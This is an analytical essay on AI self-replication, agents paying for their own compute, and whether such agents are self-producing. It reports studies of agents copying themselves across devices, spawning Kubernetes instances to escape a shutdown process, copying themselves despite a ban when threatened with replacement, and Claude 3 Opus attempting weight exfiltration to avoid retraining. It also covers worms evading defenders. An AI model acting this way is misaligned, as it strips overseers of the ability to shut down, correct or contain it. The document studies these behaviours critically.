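Agents that need a data centre are easier to find and switch off than agents that could run on ordinary gadgets. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested how close small models are to spreading across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

Researchers found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the separate steps of copying themselves. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, leaving notes for later copies also helped small models. Success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. But the small models made mistakes when combining the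 steps, and none completed the whole process.

Hardware is also a limitation. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a thousand tokens take 43 minutes, and an agent setting up a copy has to write many commands and read the results. A model that fits on a single box is faster but much weaker. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that ran on a home computer, also with 4 gigabytes of memory, and switched on a garage light that did not exist after being given control of three devices.

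In a separate experiment, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and told an agent on one of them to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two important limits that the researchers had already stated. The machines required no login, so the results are an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it.

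Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. According to Nolan, he pointed to the missing login and the explicit instruction to spread. The instruction doesn't matter much in a test of ability, which is meant to show what an agent can do if it tries. The separate server is a more serious problem, because the model installed on a device was not the one that had put it there and may not have been able to repeat the process. The experiment showed a large model installing smaller ones, which falls short of a small model copying itself. In a passage that Saxton quotes, Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

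They nonetheless expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, though the Dispute Index notes that they call the date a rough estimate. They think small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. Even so, if the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

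### Do agents copy themselves without being told to?

In all of these tests, researchers asked the agent to copy itself or to carry out part of the process. The tests therefore measure ability, and an agent that is able to copy itself may not be inclined to. The danger from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative depends on both its abilities and its inclinations, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a broad survey of AI risks, covers self-replication separately from deception and scheming.

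Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how inclined agents are to copy themselves, so they made copying easy and never mentioned it in the instructions. Each agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, a system that manages many instances of a program across a group of machines, and one command could start another instance. In the first of two scenarios, the service had too much traffic, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both added instances in all ten trials. Qwen added more than the task needed every time, and Claude never did.

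The second scenario threatened the agent's own operation. An automated process was shutting down instances of the service to save resources. An agent could respond by adding instances to its existing group, which the process would go on shrinking, or by setting up a new, separate group that the process would not touch. Zhang and colleagues call the second response an escape. The results for some of the 21 models, with ten trials each, were:

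| Model | Started a new instance | Escaped | Made more instances than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instructions went a long way towards requesting the behaviour that makes most of these models seem to want to survive. Under them, the agent was operating as the service, its main mission was to "ensure your core service remains continuously available", and it had to "take appropriate measures" if the number of instances fell. An engineer with the same instructions would probably add instances too. Because the agent was the service, keeping the service available meant keeping itself running. The scoring even counted escape as completing the task.

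The figures for making too many instances are somewhat better evidence, since nobody needed the extra ones. But the instructions didn't specify how many were enough, and keeping spares is an ordinary precaution when an agent detects that its instances are disappearing.

A variant of the first scenario is a cleaner test because copying went against the instructions. Zhang and colleagues told four models to fix the overload without using any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding instances, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90% of trials to 20%. Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, still added them in 90%. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all stopped, but their own figures show Claude Sonnet 4 adding instances in every trial. When they kept the ban and told the agent it would be shut down and replaced if it failed, o4-mini's rate rose from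 20% to 30%. They take this as a sign that models disregard limits when their survival is at stake. With ten trials, however, the rise is one extra case, and the other three models' rates did not change.

These experiments show that some agents will copy themselves when it helps with a task, even if copying is forbidden, but not that they wish to survive for its own sake. This distinction matters for predicting when agents will make copies. An agent whose task is to sort photographs has less reason to copy itself than one whose task is to stay online. The jobbing agent is closer to the second, because it has a standing instruction to keep running and earning.

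Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. The researchers first trained the model on documents that told it Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled test, the model tried to copy its weights out of the company's systems in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. No task required copying, so the result is harder to explain as obedience, but the researchers had deliberately created the situation that prompted it. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025, although models' ability to self-replicate rose steeply over the same period.

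### Defences, survival and money

An agent trying to spread on the open internet would first have to find suitable machines. Air and colleagues gave their agents the target's address, and they suspect that finding targets would be the main obstacle in practice. Few servers reachable from the internet have graphics chips large enough for these models, and fewer still are easy to break into. Many also have firewalls and monitoring, which the test servers lacked. The network on which Guan and colleagues tested their worm was also deliberately vulnerable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that defenders could still stop such a worm by fixing flaws, isolating machines and cancelling stolen credentials. They might have to work faster than they do now, because the worm used published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public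 only after its model's training had ended.

Nobody has tested how long copies would last against people trying to remove them. The worm ran for a week at a time with nobody trying to stop it, and its makers left out any concealment. Air and colleagues argue that defenders would be too slow, because a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make and organisations typically take ten days to notice an intruder. But the ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and an agent that moves tens of gigabytes of weights and then runs a graphics chip hard is easier to notice than most intruders. On machines already used for AI work, though, the same activity would look normal.

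In the experiments where agents made complete copies of themselves, the agents didn't have to pay for anything. The researchers provided the machines, and an attacker that broke into computers as some of these agents did wouldn't pay for them either. An agent that rents its servers, as the jobbing agent does, can avoid most of the difficulty of finding targets and getting past defences, but it can run only as many copies as its income covers.

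## Can AI agents earn enough to pay for their own running?

No publicly documented AI agent has yet covered its running costs for several months by selling its work. A few have held large sums, but the money came from gifts or from people speculating on cryptocurrency tokens, and others have run on an allowance. This could change soon, because the newest models complete far more freelance projects to a professional standard than models did a year ago.

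### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to a self-sovereign agent. Each level adds one of the agent's four defining properties: operational independence, resource autonomy, persistence and adaptive capability.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its credentials |
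| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, spend it and earn at least what it costs to run | The host switches off its server |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start new instances elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory | People remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own methods and code | No single company or person |

An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own money and, over some period such as a day or a week:

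expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

The agent pays for inference (running the model), tools (outside services), cloud (rented computing and storage) and transactions (fees on cryptocurrency payments). It also has to cover the money wasted on failed attempts (retries).

The jobbing agent runs its model on its own rented server, so its inference cost is part of the rent. Suppose it takes in $40 a day and spends $30, made up of $24 for the server, $2 for tools, $1 in fees and $3 on failed jobs. (The rent is in line with the dollar an hour that the Chinese company MiniMax reports for running its M2.5 model.) If a copy costs $200 to set up, the agent can afford one every 20 days. A small fall in revenue has a large effect on this:

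| Revenue per day | Left over per day | Days to save for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $10 | 20 |
| $36 | $6 | 33 |
| $32 | $2 | 100 |
| $30 | $0 | never |
| $28 | −$2 | never, and its savings shrink |

The number of instances that can run at a profit depends on demand as well as server costs. If the whole market for the agent's services is worth $70 a day, two instances can earn $35 each and stay in profit. With a third, each would earn about $23 and all three would lose money.

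An agent can meet this condition and still run out of money, because the condition is about expected revenue. If the jobbing agent has $100 left after paying for a copy, four days without a sale would use it up. An agent whose income varies and only just covers its costs on average will eventually have a bad period long enough to exhaust its savings, however large they are. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such agents to keep a reserve.

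They also consider who gets the surplus. Each copy might keep its own earnings, share a wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax once its balance passes a threshold. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers profit from them. If the jobbing agent's developer took half the surplus, the agent would need 40 days to save for a copy instead of 20.

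Qu and colleagues respond to doubts that agents can make a profit by arguing that an agent only has to be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. The point about narrow work seems right. Earning only some of the time is harder, because an agent that gives up its server in a slow month needs a person or another program to restart it later.

### An agent that stops when it cannot pay

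The open-source agent Automaton has this budget built into its program. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), its creator, Sigil Wen, wants an agent with a wallet to rent computers and pay for its own model calls without a human approving each step. The project's own description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, calls it "the first AI that can earn its own existence". This is a promoter's claim, and the description gives no figures for what any automaton has earned.

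When someone first starts the program, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and asks for a name, an initial instruction and the creator's address. From then on, the agent's balance determines how it runs:

- with plenty of credit, it uses a leading model and wakes often;
- when credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks;
- when credit is nearly gone, it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of revenue;
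- at zero, it stops.

A successful automaton can copy itself by renting another machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing the copy's instructions. The automaton's creator gave it a written constitution that puts avoiding harm above survival.

Cutting costs gives an agent more time, but it can also reduce what the agent earns. Suppose the jobbing agent earns $28 a day and spends $30. If a cheaper model cut its costs to $20 but its revenue to $15, its daily loss would grow from $2 to $5.

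Someone has to put the first money into an agent's new wallet, and Automaton includes a command that lets the creator add more. The agents run on Conway Cloud, whose servers Wen buys, and use models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* presents the first-person account of one agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, paying for its computing in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The account is evidence that the payment system works, but it doesn't establish that the agent earned the money it spent.

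### Gifts and token speculation

The agents that have held the most money did not get it by selling services. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, created the chatbot Truth Terminal as performance art, and it became known for provocative and absurd posts on X. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the bot asked for funding and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. This was closer to a gift than to payment for work, although the paper calls it an investment. Traders later valued GOAT, a cryptocurrency token associated with the bot, at $1 billion.

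A gift of $50,000 would cover the jobbing agent's costs for about four and a half years, even if it sold nothing. For an agent whose only goal is to keep running, donations work as well as earnings. But Truth Terminal attracted money partly because it was new and strange, and later bots that ask for money won't have that advantage.

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024, tried to give AI agents a regular income from token speculation. Each agent issued a memecoin, a token that people trade mainly because it is getting attention, and was meant to pay for its computing from the proceeds. An agent could make offspring with slightly different settings once its token's total value reached $500,000, but had to shut itself down if that didn't happen within a set period, such as 14 days.

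Hu and Rong followed the agents' posts and transactions for several months and interviewed two of the developers. The agents produced 13 offspring over four generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held $114,072, and its token had a market value of $1.1 million. The market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and nobody could have sold them all at that price. The wallet balance, if the agent could spend it at face value, would pay the jobbing agent's bills for ten years.

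Token speculation can fund an agent for a long time, but it is unreliable. Automated traders watched for new launches and bought up the offspring's tokens before anyone else could. The developers had to write two rounds of defences, although the project's rules were supposed to leave the agents to survive without help. The developers could also use a kill switch to shut down any agent. The agents found their buyers on X, which requires a verified phone number for accounts that post through its developer interface. Qu and colleagues similarly criticise most agents of this kind for having a single source of income, which they can lose if a platform changes its rules.

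Phala Network and Conway Research also provide the computing that their agents pay for, so they have a commercial reason to promote agents that buy their own servers.

None of these agents is a legal person. Qu and colleagues explain that when software causes harm, legal responsibility currently falls on its developers, deployers or operators. An agent can control a wallet, but a person or company has to answer the claim if a customer sues.

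### Six agents with $600 each

The best-documented attempt to make agents pay for their own running is a Japanese research project described in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six agents built on OpenClaw, each with a starting balance of $600 and no assigned task. Every model call reduced an agent's balance, and an agent that reached zero was supposed to stop. The researchers later removed OpenClaw's default instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. They also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made technical changes the agents requested.

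No agent earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out. From 9 May 2026, the researchers kept the agents running on an allowance of $15 a day.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, based on a thread on X, gives a more dramatic account. It reports that five agents died and the sixth, sami, survived by finding freelance work. The article advises readers to check the primary source, which contradicts this account. All six agents continued, and all, including sami, depended on the allowance.

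The first income that Masumori and colleagues credit to an agent acting on its own came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. That covers eight hours of the allowance. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on its blog samiopenlife, sami reports an earlier payment of $50 from one client, for whom it built a bot in its second week. The researchers describe the $5 as the first income from outside the tasks they assigned, which suggests the $50 job came through them.

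The $2,370 total is less certain. It equals 79 days at $30 a day, but sami gave the same total on day 75, in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*. Its day-58 post, *What $15 a Day Buys You*, gives a budget of $15 a day and a total of $870. By the researchers' account, the total was $600 plus $15 a day from 9 May, or about $1,100 by day 79. On these figures, sami had earned between 2% and 5% of what it cost to run.

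Sami kept trying to earn money. It wrote for the programming site dev.to for about a month until the site banned it without explanation. A Japanese platform suspended its account. One marketplace for AI agents rejected every bid Sami made, and another listed Sami but brought it no jobs. Masumori and colleagues think the agents failed to earn for two reasons. Websites use phone checks and puzzles to keep out programs, so agents struggle to get accounts. The agents were also much worse at finding useful work for themselves than at doing work they were given. Sami ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more recent models may find work more easily, but they would face the same checks.

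Other reports of income offer weaker evidence. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the site of an AI-run company with a $100 budget and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. A human opened its accounts and provided a prepaid card. A log from its second day records no sales, which proves little. It also includes a mention of an AI running a similar business that had reported no revenue after about 200 days. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by someone whose agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That income, about $29 a day, would nearly cover the jobbing agent's costs, but it is one person's report of one week.

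Several of these agents were selling products about AIs like themselves. Sami's book was about living AI, and Running Unattended's product is a $39 guide to setting up an AI-run business. Some of this income may come from people paying for the novelty of something made by an AI. The jobbing agent would instead have to find customers who just want their web shop fixed.

### Work that clients would accept

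The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do ordinary paid work, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

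The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's figures, reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The same figures put Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

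This increase may be enough to turn a loss into a profit. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If an agent spent the full $150 every time and earned $600 only when its work was good enough, it would break even at a 25% success rate. Fable 5, at 15.8%, would lose an average of about $55 per project, while Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, would make about $98.

These figures are rough. They rest on the assumptions that the projects an agent completes are worth as much as the ones it fails, and that Fable 5.2 spends no more than its predecessor. They also leave out possible refunds and bad reviews from dissatisfied clients. At a success rate of 41.3%, nearly six in ten clients would receive work that fell short.

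The agent could avoid this by not submitting bad work, but agents are poor at recognising it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected project files as a client would. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. Checking is easier for the jobbing agent, since it can run a program and see whether it works.

The index doesn't test whether an AI can find clients. Every project comes with a brief and the necessary files, and Sami had trouble before reaching that stage. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that benchmarks like this one use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can do a whole job.

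Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a business over time. The agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, with unreliable suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2, plus $100 per million tokens of output, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. The test is unusual in including this charge, as Qu and colleagues complain that hardly any tests measure an agent's revenue and running costs together.

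In a version where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If it also started with $500, it made about $29 a day. The models at first coordinated their prices, which is generally illegal for real competitors, so the balance may overstate what an honest business would have made.

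Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase was unprofitable, partly because customers could exploit the model's discounts. Results improved in the second phase, but the companies had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles at once, so it isn't clear which changes helped. People also did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose agents chose the stock and set the prices, while the company's staff could refill the machines for a fee.

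### Cheaper models and longer tasks

Models are getting cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The previous version cost $10 and $50, as Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Lower prices might make it easier for an agent to break even.

But customers can buy the same cheap models themselves, so they may not need the agent. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that the freelance platform Upwork has acknowledged that AI is reducing business on contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the first quarter, but the average income from each fell by 13%. If the jobbing agent's costs fell by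 20%, like the price of Fable, and its revenue fell by 13%, it would have $10.80 left each day instead of $10.

AI agents have no degrees or careers, but they could still win work from human freelancers by charging less. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of more than two million Upwork contracts. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one.

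Programming jobs that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, so being able to complete longer tasks should help agents with programming. A freelance agent could then take on larger contracts, which clients are less able to handle themselves with a chatbot. The benefit is less clear in other kinds of freelance work. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took the human professional longer, so length doesn't explain why those projects are hard for them.

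Being able to complete longer tasks would also help an agent manage its own affairs, because a mistake in its accounts or a forgotten deadline can affect everything it does afterwards. But neither cheaper nor more reliable models would have saved sami's account on dev.to. The jobbing agent sells through a marketplace account that its developer set up. If the marketplace asks for proof of identity after the developer has lost interest, the agent could lose its customers even if its work is still good and it still has plenty of money.

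## Does paying for and copying itself amount to self-production?

An agent might fail to produce itself only because it runs its business badly. To set that possibility aside, suppose that the jobbing agent always finds customers, no marketplace closes its account, it pays every bill on time and all its copies work. If it still falls short of self-production, doing the same things more skilfully won't help.

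Montévil and Mossio's closure test requires finding out what maintains each part, and whether the trail leads back to the agent:

| Part | What wears it out | Who makes it | Who repairs or replaces it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not use, but the disk that holds them can fail | The model's developer, by training | Whoever publishes the file | Downloads the file again if it is lost |
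| Scaffold | Not use, but websites and software libraries change and it stops working | The agent's developer and other programmers | The agent | Rewrites the code |
| Memory files | Entries go out of date | The agent, apart from the developer's standing instruction | The agent | Writes, corrects and backs up the files |
| Credentials and wallet | Keys expire, and spending empties the wallet | The developer and the companies that issue the accounts | The issuing companies, when the agent applies | Renews the credentials and earns the money |
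| Host machine | Disks, fans and power supplies fail | Server manufacturers | Data-centre staff | Pays rent |
| Chips | Heat and electrical stress | Chip manufacturers | Data-centre staff, who swap in new ones | Pays rent, and adds to the wear |
| Power and network | Equipment ages, and running the agent uses up electricity | Power and telecoms companies | Their engineers | Pays for both through the rent |

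The agent's scaffold and memory files help produce each other. The model and scaffold together write the memory files, which might include a note on what to do when the marketplace changes its login page. When the page changes, the agent follows the note to rewrite the scaffold. Neither the scaffold nor the note is used up in the process, so both count as constraints. On a literal reading of Montévil and Mossio's definition, the two form a closed set.

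The hardware is outside this loop. A technician replaces a failed disk in the same way no matter who is renting the server. Something constrains a process only if the process would go differently without it, and the repair would go the same way without the agent. The agent's rent determines who uses the server. If the agent stopped paying, the host would rent the same machine to someone else.

Rent from all customers together pays for new servers, so if agents became a large part of the hosting business, their spending would affect how many servers exist. But the chip factory's equipment and engineers would still determine how silicon becomes a chip. A system that included the factory and the power company might be closed, but it would be the industrial economy, which doesn't need the jobbing agent.

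### Copying a file and making a part

The agent copies its weights bit for bit. The model uses them for every word it writes, but they are the same after a thousand jobs as they were at the start. A bacterium, by contrast, has to keep replacing its enzymes, and it uses its existing enzymes to make the new ones. The agent doesn't need to remake its weights, and its work doesn't remake them.

An agent also doesn't need to be running to be copied. A technician could copy the disk of a server that had been switched off for a year, and the copy would start normally. A dead bacterium can't divide, because division relies on the same processes that kept it alive.

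*Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) quotes an older version of this contrast from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. A watchmaker has to make the parts before fitting them together, whereas an animal grows its organs from a single cell. A new instance of the jobbing agent is put together like a watch, from a finished server, model and scaffold.

To produce weights in the relevant sense, the agent would have to train a model. Training a leading model from scratch costs more than $100 million, and an agent that saves $10 a day would need about 27,000 years to save that much. Adjusting an existing model costs far less, and an agent could do it using records of its own jobs. Its past work would then shape the weights that guide its future work, so the weights would become part of the loop, along with the scaffold and notes. This is probably the largest step towards self-production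 that a software agent could take without making hardware.

### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build another machine like itself. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was struck that factories are more complicated than the machines they make, while organisms reproduce without losing complexity and seem able to become more complex over time.

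In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), he imagines a large container in which elementary parts float around in practically unlimited supply. An automaton floats among them, picks them up and joins them together. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes how his design works. The automaton carries a tape with a coded description of its own machinery, and it has three units:

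- a building unit, which reads the tape as instructions and builds the machine it describes;
- a copying unit, which duplicates the tape;
- a control unit, which coordinates the other two.

The automaton has to use the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. If the tape had to describe the offspring's tape as well as its machinery, it would need to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on without end. The copying unit avoids this by duplicating the tape, so the tape has to describe only the machinery. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes a version made of cells on a grid, in which the constructor builds an inactive machine and then sends a signal to start it.

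The jobbing agent copies itself in a similar way. It follows an installation script as instructions, copies the file of weights without interpreting it, and issues a command that starts the new instance. The big difference is that the parts available to it include entire working servers. Von Neumann warned that anyone who chose parts as complex as whole organisms would have "killed the problem", because the parts would already do what the theory was supposed to explain.

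Von Neumann's automaton also shows that a machine can reproduce without continually producing itself. It builds offspring, but a finished automaton has no process for replacing its own worn parts. He noticed this limitation in the hardware of his day, remarking that a damaged membrane rebuilds itself but a short-circuited vacuum tube does not. Most human nerve cells, by contrast, never divide but keep renewing their membranes and proteins for decades.

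Successful copying is therefore not evidence of self-production. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every run of Air and colleagues' tests, it would have been no closer to making any of its own parts.

### What happens when the money runs out

If the agent doesn't always succeed, a bad month could empty its wallet. The hosting company would then shut down the server, and the agent would stop. If someone had kept a copy of the disk, they could load it onto another server a year later and put $100 in the wallet, and the agent would look for its next job with its weights and notes unchanged. But a bacterium that starves for long enough breaks down, and adding sugar afterwards doesn't revive it.

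Froese and Ziemke argue that a robot that runs out of energy "still remains to be the same system" because its identity consists in how its designer arranged its material. An organism, by contrast, stops existing when its activity stops.

This isn't quite right, because some organisms can be paused. Bacterial spores survive for years with almost no metabolism, and clinics freeze embryos and thaw them later. It is better to compare the agent with an active organism. An active bacterium would soon lose its enzymes if it stopped making them, whereas the agent's weights would last just as long whether the agent was working or idle.

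The threats also differ in their source, because nobody can exempt a bacterium from needing energy, but other people wrote the rule that stops the agent when it can't pay. If the hosting company forgot to send a bill, the agent would run just as well with an empty wallet.

But the agent is still precarious in some ways. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They argue that each kind depends on which features of a system are fixed from the outset and which emerge, since the emergent ones fall apart without upkeep. Their example is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn cells on and off. A collision can destroy the glider, but nothing that happens to it can damage the grid or the rules.

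The jobbing agent can be divided in a similar way. Most of its parts, including its weights and the rule that it must pay rent, are fixed. Its solvency is precarious because its balance, its customers and the accuracy of its notes last only as long as it keeps working to maintain them.

### Is money the agent's food?

The strongest case for calling the agent self-producing starts from how easily it could run out of money. Its server uses electricity and the chips wear out, and the rent has to cover both. If the agent stopped working, it would soon lose the server, and any credentials it neglected would lapse. The jobbing agent avoids this by working. Each day it spends most of its fees on the computing and other services that let it earn the next day's fees, much as an animal uses the energy in its food to find more food. It can also act before a shortage becomes critical, for example by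 moving to a cheaper server when its balance starts to fall. Di Paolo called this pattern of behaviour adaptivity.

The argument is stronger still for a line of copies. Instances stop when their servers fail or their money runs out, and the surviving instances start new ones. The line continually produces the members that sustain it, which sounds much like the definition of autopoiesis, with whole instances as the components. A line can also die out irreversibly. Anyone can download the open-weight model again, but if the last copy of the memory files and the wallet's key disappears, nobody can recover the records or the money.

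Much of this is right. The agent depends on its own activity, and if it reacts to a falling balance in time, it passes the behavioural part of the adaptivity test. But money does less for the agent than food does for an animal, which burns some of its food for energy and builds its body from the rest. The agent's money buys hours on a standard server that the host would sell to anyone. A line of copies likewise makes new instances only by putting files on servers that other people built.

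The jobbing agent is more like a small business than an animal. A bakery pays for its oven out of what it earns with the oven, and it closes if it can't pay. Varela's wider notion of autonomy doesn't require a system to make its components, so it might cover both the bakery and the agent. Froese and Ziemke note that Varela extended that notion to social systems but objected when people called social institutions autopoietic, complaining that they "confuse autopoiesis with autonomy". The agent is a plausible candidate for autonomy in his wider sense, but a poor one for autopoiesis.

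### Language models with memory, money and editable code

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) tests language models such as those behind ChatGPT against the definition of agency that Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed in 2009. It concludes that the models lack individuality and normativity and only partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. It therefore calls the models automata, meaning that they can carry out complicated operations without supervision but don't define their own identity or norms.

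Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's reasons apply to a model on its own but not to the jobbing agent. This is clearest for interactional asymmetry, the requirement that a system be the source of some of its interactions. They object that a language model keeps no internal state and only responds to prompts, and compare it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes. They also grant that scaffolds with memory, planning and tools make a model less reactive, since its earlier outputs shape what it does later. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the jobbing agent. Its files carry information from one job to the next, a timer activates it without a customer's message, and it decides whom to approach. It can also rewrite the code that sets the timer. A developer had to start the agent, but this doesn't distinguish it from a bacterium, which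 doesn't start itself either.

On normativity, they point out that ChatGPT often fails to recognise its mistakes unless someone asks about them. The jobbing agent runs the code it writes, sees the error messages and tries again, so it detects at least some of its failures without human help. They also object that a model's standards come from its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, which lies outside the model's own operation. The budget gives the agent an additional standard, because a job that costs more than it earns is bad for its finances whatever its training rewarded.

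Is this standard the agent's own? Paul Bourgine and John Stewart used the example of a hypothetical robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. They argued that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic, provided it acts to satisfy a "viability constraint". Froese and Ziemke imagine adding a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. Crossing the line would matter to the experimenter but not to the robot.

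An empty wallet is a different kind of limit from the line on the table, because the agent really does stop. But it stops because a company enforces a rule, and it tries to avoid stopping because a developer told it to keep running. If someone deleted that instruction, the agent might let its balance run down without doing anything about it. A bacterium has no such instruction to delete. The objection from normativity therefore survives in a weaker form. The agent's finances give it a standard that affects its survival, but its reason for caring about that standard comes from someone else. (Whether it could adopt principles of its own is a separate matter.)

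Barandiaran and Almendros's strongest argument is about individuality. They argue that people create and maintain language models, and people still do this for most of the jobbing agent's parts. They also say it is hard to tell whether the system is the text being processed, the mathematical operations or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. A scaffold makes this harder. If two instances have the same weights and a shared wallet but separate memories, it is unclear whether they are one agent or two.

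But they don't require individuality to come from metabolism. They argue that a person's habits form a network that sustains itself through action and gives the person an identity beyond the biological one. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) describes how robotics researchers turned to this idea because machines that physically produce themselves had proved so hard to build. These researchers look for stable patterns of behaviour that keep themselves going.

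The jobbing agent might develop such patterns through its notes. Suppose it records that repairing web shops pays well. It takes on more of these jobs and gets good reviews, which bring in similar work, so it writes a new note with more confidence. Acting on the note keeps the pattern going. Unlike a habit, a text file doesn't fade when it goes unused, but a scaffold could delete notes that the agent had stopped using, and the agent could write that code itself. The notes seem a more promising place to look for a self-produced identity than the hosting bill, but a single profitable specialism is far from the network of habits that makes up a person.

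Barandiaran and Almendros also thought that agents might be unable to carry out long plans without accumulating errors. This doubt is much less plausible now that agents complete whole freelance projects to a professional standard. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this doubt, however, because a more competent agent could have the same relation to its hardware.

### What would a self-producing machine need?

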